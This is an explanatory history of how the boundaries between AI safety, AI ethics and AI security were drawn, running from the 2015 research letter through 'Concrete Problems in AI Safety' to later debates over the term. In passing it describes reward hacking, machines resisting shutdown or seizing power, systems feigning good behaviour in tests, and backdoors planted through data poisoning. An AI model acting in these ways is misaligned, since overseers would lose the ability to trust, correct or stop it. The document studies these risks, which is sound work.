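# How the line between AI safety and AI ethics was drawn and contested

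## What AI safety, ethics and security study, and how fields mark their borders

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can fail at the task their makers set, treat some people worse than others, help criminals or, on some forecasts, escape human control. Researchers who try to prevent such harm mostly work under one of three names: AI safety, AI ethics and AI security. The fields overlap, and people inside them disagree about what each should cover. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) describes a talk given in November 2022 by Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had joined the company OpenAI that year to work on safety for a year. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were roughly the same thing, and said he had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks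 the remark is exaggerated but contains more truth than one might wish.

### What each field studies

AI safety, in the widest sense, is research on preventing harm from AI systems, but how much of that harm the field covers is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defines it to include any project aimed at reducing harm from AI, whereas Häggström describes a field concerned mainly with the survival of humanity. Another usage, influenced heavily by a 2016 research agenda, centres on accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from a machine learning system's design or training.

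Safety researchers typically ask whether a system pursues the goal its makers intended, whether it will keep doing so in unfamiliar conditions, and whether people could notice and stop it if it did not. They run experiments on trained models, study the models' internal workings, and argue from theory about systems that do not exist yet. They publish at the general machine learning conferences, but much of their discussion happens elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about the gravest risks built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia.

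In AI safety, alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. This is difficult because engineers cannot put an intention directly into a machine, so they train it by rewarding something measurable that stands in for the intention. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Häggström links the two by arguing that engineers may before long build machines far better than people at the mental skills needed to take over the world, and that without great care those machines may end up with goals quite unlike ours. He adds that almost any goal would give a capable machine reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. An early backer of research on this problem was effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

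AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI in use. Häggström's list of its subjects includes biased systems, faked videos that mislead voters, privacy, intellectual property and AI's energy use. Researchers ask who gains from a system, who loses, and who is responsible when it goes wrong. They compare a system's results across groups of people, interview those it affects, and draw on law and philosophy. Many treat AI as sociotechnical, meaning they study the technology together with the people and institutions around it. They publish mainly at two conferences, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society).

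AI security is research on protecting AI systems from attackers. Researchers ask what an attacker could achieve by controlling, for example, some of the training data or the text that a user types in. They often find out by attacking the system themselves, and they publish mostly at computer security conferences. Governments use the term more broadly, to include preventing criminal or hostile use of AI. This broader meaning covers misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, which many safety researchers also consider part of their field.

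Writers often sort ethics from safety by time, assigning near-term problems to ethics and long-term ones to safety. Häggström would drop these labels. He notes that in 2020 the most ambitious forecast of when AI would transform the world had a median date about three decades away, and that by 2024 many forecasts had shrunk to less than ten years. He finds it confusing to call an event "long-term" when leading experts expect it this decade. Häggström says his own contributions lie mostly on the safety side, and a reader who distrusts short forecasts could keep the old terms. But people who disagree about the forecasts can hardly use them to define the fields, and the kind of harm is a steadier marker than the date. The fields also don't match the camps in public argument about AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes these camps as a range of competing voices rather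 than two opposing sides.

### One hiring model under three labels

In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) points out that hiring algorithms that discriminate against women and racial minorities caused harm well before the current generation of AI. A hypothetical case shows how such harm can fall within any of the three fields.

Suppose a company trains a model on ten years of job applications, each marked "hired" or "not hired", to predict the mark from the rest of the application. Over those years, its managers hired 30 of every 100 qualified men who applied and 15 of every 100 equally qualified women. A model that fits these records perfectly will give a qualified man a score of 0.30 and a qualified woman 0.15. If the company then interviews everyone who scores above 0.20, it will interview all of the qualified men and none of the women. The model and the cut-off together therefore produce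 a larger disparity than the managers did. Deleting each applicant's sex from the files may change little, because other details, such as the name of a women's college, can indicate it.

A safety researcher who thinks in terms of accidents will say that the model has the wrong objective. The company wanted people who would do the job well, but training rewarded the model for agreeing with past managers. The remedy is to change what the model predicts, perhaps to performance after two years in the job, and to test the new version before anyone relies on it. This is hard because the company has no performance records for the women it turned away.

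An ethics researcher can accept all of that and still object, asking whose past the model is copying and why today's applicants should suffer for it. If the company had wanted only to automate its managers' judgement, the model would be working as intended and there would be no accident in the strict sense, but the women would be no better off. On this view, the remedies lie largely outside the model. The company could publish its selection rates for men and women, let rejected applicants appeal to a person, name someone responsible for the results, or give up automatic screening.

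The case becomes a security matter only if someone has tampered with the data. Suppose an employee with a grudge changed women's applications from "hired" to "not hired", an attack called data poisoning. The company should then restrict who can alter the records, trace the changes, and retrain the model on a clean copy. Those measures would not fix the original problem, in which nobody altered the managers' records.

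A model can have a bad objective and reproduce an injustice at the same time, so more than one label can apply to it. But the label affects who takes charge of the problem: machine learning engineers, auditors and lawyers, or the security team. Whoever takes charge also gets the budget and the authority to say when the problem is solved. People therefore have a reason to prefer the label that would put them in charge, a kind of preference sociologists had studied long before the disputes over AI.

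### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary-work for the ways people mark their field off from others. Philosophers such as Karl Popper had looked for the feature that separates science from everything else, whereas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists draw the line in practice, when jobs, grants or public trust depend on it. He argued that they attribute to science characteristics chosen to contrast it favourably with some other activity.

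Gieryn found that scientists draw such boundaries for three purposes. They may want to expand their authority into territory that another profession claims. They may want to expel rivals from within, as Edinburgh's anatomists did in the early nineteenth century with the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the bumps of the skull. The anatomists prevailed. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, failed to get a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section. Or scientists may want to protect their autonomy. In 1982, when the Reagan administration was trying to restrict scientific communication that might help the Soviet military, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic university research from its technological applications and asked the government to leave the research alone. Yet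 the panel also reminded legislators that American technology depended on that research.

Gieryn's most detailed case, an example of expansion, is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few posts and little public money. The churches stood in his way because they held authority over beliefs about nature and over much of education. Engineers and craftsmen were also an obstacle because they had built the steam engines and telegraphs, and many Britons believed they had done so without help from science.

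Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion. He said it improved the nation's material life and tested its theories against the facts, which theologians would not do. When he contrasted science with engineering, he described it in almost the opposite way. Science was now theoretical, because it looked for the principles that explain the facts, and scientists sought knowledge for its own sake while mechanics sought profit. It no more needed a practical use to justify it than Homer's *Iliad* did. This second description also supported the case for government funding, because if industrial profit were the whole point of research, the government could tell industrialists to pay for it, as Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, often did.

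Science is both practical and pure, and both empirical and theoretical, so Tyndall could truthfully describe it either way. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith. Tyndall's interests explain which description he gave to which audience. It is less certain that his campaign worked. By 1914 public spending on civil research had reached £2 million, an unprecedented share of the civil budget, but Gieryn says only that Tyndall's ideology "seems" to have helped, and the figures don't isolate its effect from that of other changes in those decades.

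Applying this theory to AI research extends it beyond Gieryn's three cases. In each of them someone draws a line around science itself, whereas AI safety and AI ethics are both branches of research. He thought the same style was "no doubt useful" for separating disciplines and specialties from one another, but he did not work through such a case in that paper.

Gieryn later added a limit to the theory. His 2008 essay *Cultural Boundaries* distinguishes unsettled boundaries, which people openly fight over, from settled ones, which they take for granted. A 2005 trial in Pennsylvania over the teaching of intelligent design forced lawyers on both sides to say what science is, and they gave incompatible answers. In a new laboratory building at Stanford University, researchers from medicine, engineering and physics worked side by side without raising the question. Boundary-work happens when someone's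 credibility has been challenged, as in the trial. Gieryn does not regard the Stanford building as neutral, though. Its movable benches and open floors suited a competitive, commercial idea of research, which nobody who worked there seemed to debate.

### Boundary objects and epistemic cultures

Groups with different aims can also cooperate across a border. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, needed help from collectors, patrons and university administrators who did not share his interest in evolutionary theory. They cooperated partly because Grinnell set strict methods for collecting, and partly through what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, such as animal species and the map of California. These were loose enough for each group to use in its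 own way, yet stable enough for all of them to recognise. Wang argues that "AI safety" now plays this part. As he reads it, President Biden's executive order on AI used "safety" for concerns ranging from civil rights to biosecurity, so that people who meant different things by the word could support the same document. In *This is Not a Boundary Object*, Star complained that later writers had focused on flexible meaning and neglected the rest of the idea, including the working arrangements that such objects serve. Her complaint partly applies to Wang, who shows that the meaning of safety varies but says less about any daily work that the shared word makes possible.

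Some borders between fields exist because researchers have learned to establish facts in different ways. Karin Knorr Cetina called the results epistemic cultures, "cultures that create and warrant knowledge", an idea she developed from fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory. Kruse and Silvast, in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures* (which is not about AI alignment), explain that she was less interested in particular findings than in the "machineries" that produced them, meaning a field's instruments, methods and habits of proof. Different machinery would have produced different knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, apply the concept to researchers who concentrate on existential risk. They trace how that community develops and spreads its ideas through web forums, career advice, forecasts of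 AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. An ethics researcher used to audits and interviews may consider a forecast weak evidence, and a safety researcher may consider an audit of today's systems irrelevant, without either of them trying to protect their own field.

### Telling boundary-work from a division of labour

Every field has to leave things out, and doing so is not always boundary-work. A heart surgeon who refers a patient with a broken leg to a colleague is just dividing up the work. A researcher who places biased hiring outside AI safety may be doing more than that. Gieryn gives no checklist for telling the two apart, but his cases suggest what to look for.

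The best evidence that interests shape the line is that it moves with the audience. Tyndall described science as useful when he faced the clergy, but as above mere usefulness when he faced the engineers. If an AI company counts its fairness tests as safety work when a legislator asks what it spends on safety, but leaves them out when it tells a funder what safety research is, its interests explain the difference better than any view about the subject does. In an ordinary division of labour, the line should stay roughly the same across audiences and move when the methods or problems change.

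Another sign of boundary-work is that speakers rank their own field above the other, because Gieryn's definition requires a flattering contrast. "We study the real dangers and they study politics" and "we study real harms and they study science fiction" both rank the fields, while "we study accidents and they study discrimination" only divides the work between them.

The speaker's possible gains at that moment also matter, such as a grant, a seat on a committee or freedom from a regulation, and so does whether people in neighbouring fields lose something as a result, as Combe did. Such evidence proves little by itself, because researchers routinely describe their work to funders and most of those descriptions are harmless.

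Some findings would count against a charge of boundary-work. One would be that researchers drew the line against their own interests, for instance by disclaiming a topic that funders are eager to support. Another would be that they gave problems to researchers on the other side and used the results. The charge would also be weaker if the difference between the fields followed from training and method, as Knorr Cetina's account would suggest.

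A line that people drew to protect their own interests may still be in the right place. The Edinburgh anatomists were protecting their positions when they rejected phrenology, but they were also right about it.

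## How papers and conferences set accidents apart, 2014 to 2022

Before 2015, most of the main writers on the dangers of very capable AI worked outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote about "friendly AI", a machine whose goals would keep it beneficial to people however capable it became. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that such goals would be very hard to specify. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy drew an early line between safety and ethics. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts that in 2013 he proposed "AI safety engineering" as an alternative to machine ethics, which he thought misguided. But machine ethics was the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines, and it had little to do with the study of biased systems.

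### The 2015 letter and its single programme

Early in 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held a private conference for AI researchers and specialists in other fields. The institute and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), on 11 January. It called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which it explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The signatories included Bostrom and Yudkowsky; Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, three of the best-known machine learning researchers; and Oren Etzioni, who publicly doubted that advanced AI posed a long-term risk.

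The short letter refers readers to a longer document for details, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark 2016). The paper, which *AI Magazine* printed in 2015, divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities begin with economics, including which jobs machines will take over and whether a basic income would help. Next are law and ethics, including who is liable when a self-driving car kills someone, whether autonomous weapons can comply with humanitarian law, and how surveillance affects privacy. The paper then turns to computer science, under four headings: verification, validity, security and control.

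The paper uses a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell's textbook, to show how verification and validity differ. Suppose the robot's makers reward it for the amount of dirt it sucks up. They might prove mathematically that it maximises that amount, which would verify the system ("Did I build the system right?"). But the robot could collect the most dirt by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and sucking the dirt up again, so the system would still be invalid ("Did I build the right system?"). Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the robot, and control means being able to correct it once it is running.

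Ethics also appears in the engineering part of the programme. Russell and his co-authors point out that building a well-behaved system requires deciding what good behaviour is in that application, and they expect that writing a self-driving car's emergency rules will need both ethicists and computer scientists. But the long-term half of the paper has only the four technical headings and leaves out economics and law, as if they were questions only for the near future. Neither half has a heading for discrimination. The paper mentions race, class and gender in connection with who loses income to automation, not in connection with biased algorithms.

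In Star and Griesemer's terms, "robust and beneficial" was a fairly good boundary object. Etzioni and Yudkowsky could both sign the letter, though they disagreed about what was likely to go wrong. The grants the institute awarded later that year gave the phrase some practical use.

### What counted as an accident

In June 2016 six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), a research agenda on the much narrower subject of accidents. The paper defines these as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, are not careful enough about the learning process or make other mistakes in implementing machine learning. It also describes an accident from the designer's side, as a case where someone had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for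 it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

This definition covers only harmful behaviour that departs from what the designer had in mind, so it excludes deliberate attacks and harm that a designer foresaw and accepted.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts five problems by where in the design process the fault arises, and illustrates each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Two come from a wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker than going round it (a negative side effect). One rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision or cover the mess up (reward hacking). A third problem, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows the right objective but cannot often check whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the owner about every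 object it finds. The last two arise during learning, even if the objective is right. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or bring into an office the harsh chemicals it learned to use in a factory (distributional shift).

Much of the paper is about turning such mishaps into problems that researchers could study by experiment. One of these is side effects. Nobody can list everything the robot should leave alone, so Amodei and colleagues consider a general penalty for changing the environment. The simplest version penalises the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But a robot trained this way would also resist changes that people make, since those add to the distance too. A better version compares the future that results from the robot's actions with the future if it did nothing, so that only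 the robot's own effects count. That version has a problem when doing nothing is dangerous, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) says that a side effect everyone likes needs no penalty, and that the real aim is to avoid harming the interests of other agents, including people. This aim goes beyond the paper's definition of an accident, which is based on the designer's intentions.

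Distributional shift leads even more directly to matters that ethics researchers study. Let *p*₀(*x*) be how common an input *x* is in the training data and *p*\*(*x*) how common it is in use. If the right answer for each input stays the same, engineers can correct for the difference by giving every training example the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). Suppose dark-skinned people appear in 2% of the photographs used for training and in 20% of those users upload. Each of those training photographs then gets a weight of 0.20/0.02 = 10, and each of the others 0.80/0.98, or about 0.82. If the training set contains no photographs of dark-skinned people, reweighting cannot help, because the formula divides by zero. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that the correction becomes unreliable well before that point. It also warns that engineers cannot test whether the right answers stay the same, so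 a system that relies on this assumption may fail silently.

Amodei gave a real example of distributional shift in a podcast that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript* for the Future of Life Institute. Google's photo service had labelled photographs of black people as gorillas. By his account, the system had learned from pictures of white people and of monkeys, and it should have detected that these photographs differed from its training data. An ethics researcher would also be right to call the error racial discrimination.

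### Two borders and a footnote

Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues compare their work with that of related communities. One is a "futurist community" of academics and non-profits, including MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, that worry about the long-term implications of AI, especially superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues write that these groups had worked at a more philosophical level and had not focused much on modern machine learning, whereas their own work studies practical problems by experiment.

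"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" separates accidents from ethics in a list of "related problems", each phrased as a question. Privacy is about sensitive data such as medical records, fairness about whether systems discriminate, and transparency about understanding what a complicated system is doing. Policy covers the economic and social consequences of machine learning. The last two are security and abuse, which a footnote distinguishes. In a security problem, someone attacks a legitimate system, as when a criminal tries to fool a face recognition camera. In abuse, which most later writers call misuse, the attacker controls the system and uses it against others, as when a criminal trains a "smart hacker" program to break into websites. Both differ from accidents because someone intends harm.

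The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A company can make its camera harder to fool, but that won't stop a criminal who has trained a program of his own. The distinction works less well when one event has several causes. If an attacker succeeds only because the designers never tested the camera on unfamiliar inputs, the break-in is a security failure, but the designers' neglect looks a lot like the cause of an accident.

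"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses the word "safety" inconsistently. It says that public discussion often calls the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", which would make accidents the whole subject. But its list containing fairness and privacy is headed "Related Problems in Safety", which suggests that safety is the wider category and accidents are one part of it.

### Credibility or specialisation

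The best reason to suspect boundary-work is the unflattering contrast with the futurists. Amodei and colleagues write that extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Announcing the paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". Conn, who watched the White House workshops on AI that summer, noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, so anyone who wanted to recruit those researchers also had a good reason to leave superintelligence out.

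Amodei thought "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had won over doubters. He believed they had objected mainly to vagueness, and that they changed their minds because researchers could now write papers about the problem. He recalled headlines along the lines of "Google Gets Practical About AI Concerns", and Etzioni told a reporter that the right people were asking the right questions.

The authors also described the five problems a little differently to different audiences. Olah told readers of Google's blog that they were "minor issues today" but would matter for future systems. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which Paul Christiano wrote with Greg Brockman, called them "very practical" and noted that some had already appeared in OpenAI's training software. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Amodei said that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would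 lead to some of Bostrom's scenarios. The three descriptions cover the same problems and differ only in emphasis, unlike Tyndall's two descriptions of science, which were nearly opposites. The paper had already said that work on the problems should help with both short-term and long-term risks.

Amodei called his disagreement with Bostrom and Yudkowsky tactical. He found them thought-provoking and was glad that someone was considering extreme scenarios, but he wanted problems that he could test, so that he could find out which part of a worry was real, revise the idea and test it again. The paper partly supports his account. It describes reward hacking as a generalisation of "wireheading", a problem that the futurists had studied, and cites their work. Christiano, one of its six authors, held a grant from the Future of Life Institute. These links suggest that the paper was not an attempt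 to exclude the futurists.

The charge is weaker when applied to ethics. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" "strongly support[s]" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, calls the related problems urgent, and expects fruitful overlap with its own. Amodei told his interviewer that he was interested in fairness and that research is "a process of specialization". None of this ranks one field above another. Statements of support are easy to make, so Amodei's use of the Google case is better evidence. Someone trying to keep ethics separate from safety would be unlikely to choose that case to explain a safety problem.

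The paper therefore seems to have done some boundary-work against the futurists, though its method also differed from theirs. With ethics, it mostly divided the labour. Readers could easily mistake a definition chosen for one agenda for a definition of the field, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini are among those who have since argued for a wider definition.

### The White House workshops

In the same months, the US government sorted the same subjects into public workshops on AI. Fortune (2016) reported in May that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy planned four workshops, and the office eventually co-hosted five. The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists them: law and governance in Seattle, social good in Washington, emerging topics in Palo Alto, safety and control in Pittsburgh, and social and economic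 impacts in New York.

William Scherlis, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, organised the Pittsburgh meeting. Spice's *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control* (2016) describes its subject as the technical means of keeping AI systems safe and controlled. The speakers included people from Google, Microsoft, Uber and the Pentagon's research agency. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses the example of a self-driving car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. It also announced plans for an open call for white papers, to prepare for a technical session on how AI researchers could work with specialists in assurance, who show that systems such as aircraft are safe enough to use. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* lists Amodei as a speaker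 at that session on 27 June, six days after his paper came out.

Ten days later, on 7 July, the New York workshop took up different questions. Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google chaired it under the name AI Now, with New York University's Information Law Institute. Its themes were social inequality, health, labour and ethics. NYU Law's *NYU's Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016) quotes Crawford as asking who will benefit most from these systems, who gets to decide how they work and "who is going to face the risks". These questions apply whether or not a system does what its designer intended. The AI Now Institute says that 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop before the public evening. Bias was also a subject in Washington, where one of the two keynotes that the Computing Community Consortium (2016) describes was on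 AI and criminal justice.

The meetings on safety and on ethics took place in different cities, with mostly different speakers. The government's October report brought the two subjects back together in a single chapter, but drew the line between them in a new place. It treated fairness as the concern when AI makes decisions about people, and safety as the concern when AI controls physical equipment. The council added that the two are related "at a technical level", since in both cases engineers try to prevent unintended behaviour and to produce evidence that they have done so.

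One of the report's examples shows that it draws this line differently from the 2016 paper. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, imagined a model that detects false names on a website. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to treat a unique first name as a sign of a false one. In a small ethnic group with its own naming customs, many real first names will also be unique in the data, so the model will reject more of the group's members. The data represent the population accurately, and nobody intended this result. It is an accident by Amodei and colleagues' definition, but the government classed it as a fairness problem because the model makes decisions about people.

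The council's view of superintelligence was close to that of the 2016 authors. It said such long-term concerns should have little effect on current policy, because the best preparation was to address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible while investing in some research on later capabilities. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) nevertheless called the result "very promising" because of the recommendation to invest in that research.

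### Conferences and workshops of their own

Fairness researchers had begun meeting earlier. In December 2014 Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, at the conference now called NeurIPS. They invited work on machine learning's role in important decisions, such as those in employment, health care and policing. The workshops led to a separate conference, first held at New York University in February 2018, which also welcomed lawyers and social scientists. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, adopted the conference the following year, and it has been called FAccT since 2021.

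AIES also began in February 2018, in New Orleans, as a joint conference of the ACM and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its chairs were Francesca Rossi for AI, Huw Price for philosophy, Gary Marchant for law and Jason Furman for economics. Rossi and Price had signed the 2015 letter, and Furman had spoken at AI Now. Their call for papers listed value alignment and the control of AI alongside fairness, explanation, jobs and law, so AIES began closer to the single programme of 2015 than to the division of 2016.

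*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) notes that AI safety still had no independent conference, only workshops and panels at larger ones such as NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. One of these, the SafeAI workshop, first met at AAAI in January 2019. Its organisers included Huáscar Espinoza, an engineer of safety-critical systems, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a Cambridge centre on existential risk. Their call named negative side effects and reward hacking alongside safety standards, certification and the ethical design of AI. The 2016 paper's terms had spread, but not everyone who used them kept to the limits it had set on the subject.

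Security researchers were the last to set up a venue. Amodei and colleagues had cited Nicolas Papernot's work on attacks as security research, and in 2022 he helped launch SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning run by the engineering society IEEE. Its first call for papers, issued that year, focused on attacks and defences but also covered privacy and fairness. The conference first met in February 2023.

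None of these calls for papers kept strictly to one field. The fields stayed apart more because of who was likely to attend and review than because of what organisers excluded. A researcher could have submitted a paper on reward hacking to AIES, but would more likely have chosen a machine learning conference with a safety workshop. Organisations did not keep strictly to one field either. When Crawford and Whittaker turned AI Now into an institute in 2017, they named "safety and critical infrastructure" as one of its four domains, according to a self-description reproduced in LittleSis' *AI Now Institute*.

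### The scope redrawn in 2021

John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, also helped to write a replacement for its list, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). The new paper defines the subject as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", whereas the 2016 paper had defined it by accidents. A long-tail risk is a rare event with very large effects, such as the crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes.

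"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sets out four problems. Robustness means withstanding hazards, and monitoring means spotting them. Alignment means giving systems the right objectives and getting the systems to pursue them. Systemic safety concerns the conditions in which people use a system.

The paper includes security and abuse in AI safety, both of which the 2016 footnote had set apart. One of its examples is a face recognition system with a backdoor, a hidden flaw planted during training that lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The paper also calls for monitors that detect when people use a model for cyberattacks, manipulation or weapons research.

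The paper has a technical reason for this, which does not depend on anyone wanting to expand the field. Suppose that engineers train one model to score outcomes by how well they match human values, and a second system to get the highest score it can. The scoring model will be wrong in places, and the second system can raise its score by finding them, just as an attacker gains by finding inputs that fool a camera. The second system has no malice, but the scoring model needs the same defence against it as against an attacker. Reward hacking, which was classed as an accident in 2016, thus becomes partly a problem of robustness against adversaries, and the research can no longer be divided by whether anybody meant harm.

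Systemic safety is even further removed from the example of the office robot, because the danger comes from institutions, a familiar subject for sociotechnical researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that nuclear weapons were reliable as devices but became especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turmoil. They propose machine learning tools to defend computer networks and to help leaders make forecasts in a crisis. These remedies are still for machine learning engineers to build, and Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they chose them with their expected readers in mind.

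The paper mostly leaves fairness out. Its section on related agendas names policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, and sets them aside "for purposes of scope". Yet its discussion of alignment lists fairness among the human values that systems should learn, and raises the concern that automation may increase inequality. The exclusion is harder to defend than it was in 2016. A hiring model that works as intended and discriminates causes no accident, so the earlier definition gave a reason for leaving it to others. But such a model clearly makes the adoption of machine learning less beneficial, which brings it within the newer definition. The emphasis on rare and long-term risks gives some reason to make discrimination a lower priority, since it is neither rare nor distant, but not to exclude it.

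In December 2022 Hendrycks and others ran an ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS and asked for papers under the same four headings as "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021). "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had expressed strong support for work in the neighbouring fields of privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. "Unsolved Problems" did the same for policy, privacy, fairness and ethics, but left out security because it now counted as part of ML safety.

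## The case for keeping safety a separate field

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" does not fully discuss existential risk. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of the paper's academic audience would not have been receptive to such a discussion. Other researchers who share this concern would rather state it openly and give it its own field. They argue that losing control of very capable AI is a different technical problem from other harms, that it is serious and neglected enough to justify dedicated people and money, and that the term "safety" no longer identifies this problem if it covers every harm.

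### Why loss of control may be a different problem

The danger, as Häggström described it, is a very capable machine that takes power in pursuit of its own goals. *Loss of control*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which has roots in effective altruism, adds that people might build such systems without enough safeguards even if they know the risks.

Engineers usually make a machine safe by running it, seeing where it fails and correcting the fault. This works only if the faults show up in tests and people can try again after a failure. Neither condition may hold for a very capable system with the wrong goals. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, argues that developers cannot easily tell what goals a system has learned, because they train it much as people train a dog with treats. A clever enough system might also "play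 nice" in tests to fool them. Krueger calls finding out whether a system is trustworthy the assurance problem, and thinks it may be much harder than alignment.

The problem is still connected to today's systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) expects some present-day solutions to carry over to more capable AI, but warns that others will work now and fail later, which could give people a false sense of security. Researchers need present-day systems to study which methods will carry over. Evidence from existing systems has also become more important to the case for the danger. According to Zershaaneh, who works at 80,000 Hours, the organisation's 2022 article on existential risk from AI argued mostly from theory, while its replacement draws on recent experimental evidence.

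### How the name widened

In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls that people who feared extinction took up the term "AI safety" around 2015. He sees this as an attempt to make their concern respectable by stretching the term to cover problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and he gives "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as an example. The wider meaning caught on, and researchers popularised "existential safety" to recover the narrower one. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's new AI institute, his fellow director, Yarin Gal, called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

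Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, had given much the same account several years earlier, in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). He said people had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing extinction, at a time when computer scientists found it hard to discuss bad outcomes of any kind. He was not sure this had been a mistake, but it had led to odd remarks, such as one he had often heard, that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety".

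Krueger and Critch are more convincing about the effect than about the motive. Critch suggests reading "Concrete Problems" while pretending to find existential risk ridiculous, and says it reads perfectly well that way. But authors who wanted testable problems, as Amodei said he did, would have written the same paper.

"Alignment" went through a similar change. Krueger writes that researchers introduced the word for the hard technical part of existential safety, making a system that people could trust not to act against them. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could translate the names of fruit if a user typed a list of translated pairs for it to continue, but it did not follow instructions. Alignment methods turned such models into usable products, and engineers began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what they want. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment,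 not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger objects that a model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability, which has nothing to do with its goals.

By 2024, people were publicly disputing how broadly "safety" had come to be defined. Albergotti reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024) that the new US AI Safety Institute's mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. Yudkowsky told him that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI give fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to be more precise about every concern: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes."

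Another worry was political. Christiano had warned that if companies used alignment methods to make their models inoffensive, people annoyed by those models might turn against alignment itself. When Google's Gemini depicted America's founding fathers as Black, advocates told Albergotti that such incidents hurt the whole safety movement. Krueger says the Trump administration and technology interests have since used safety's association with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction.

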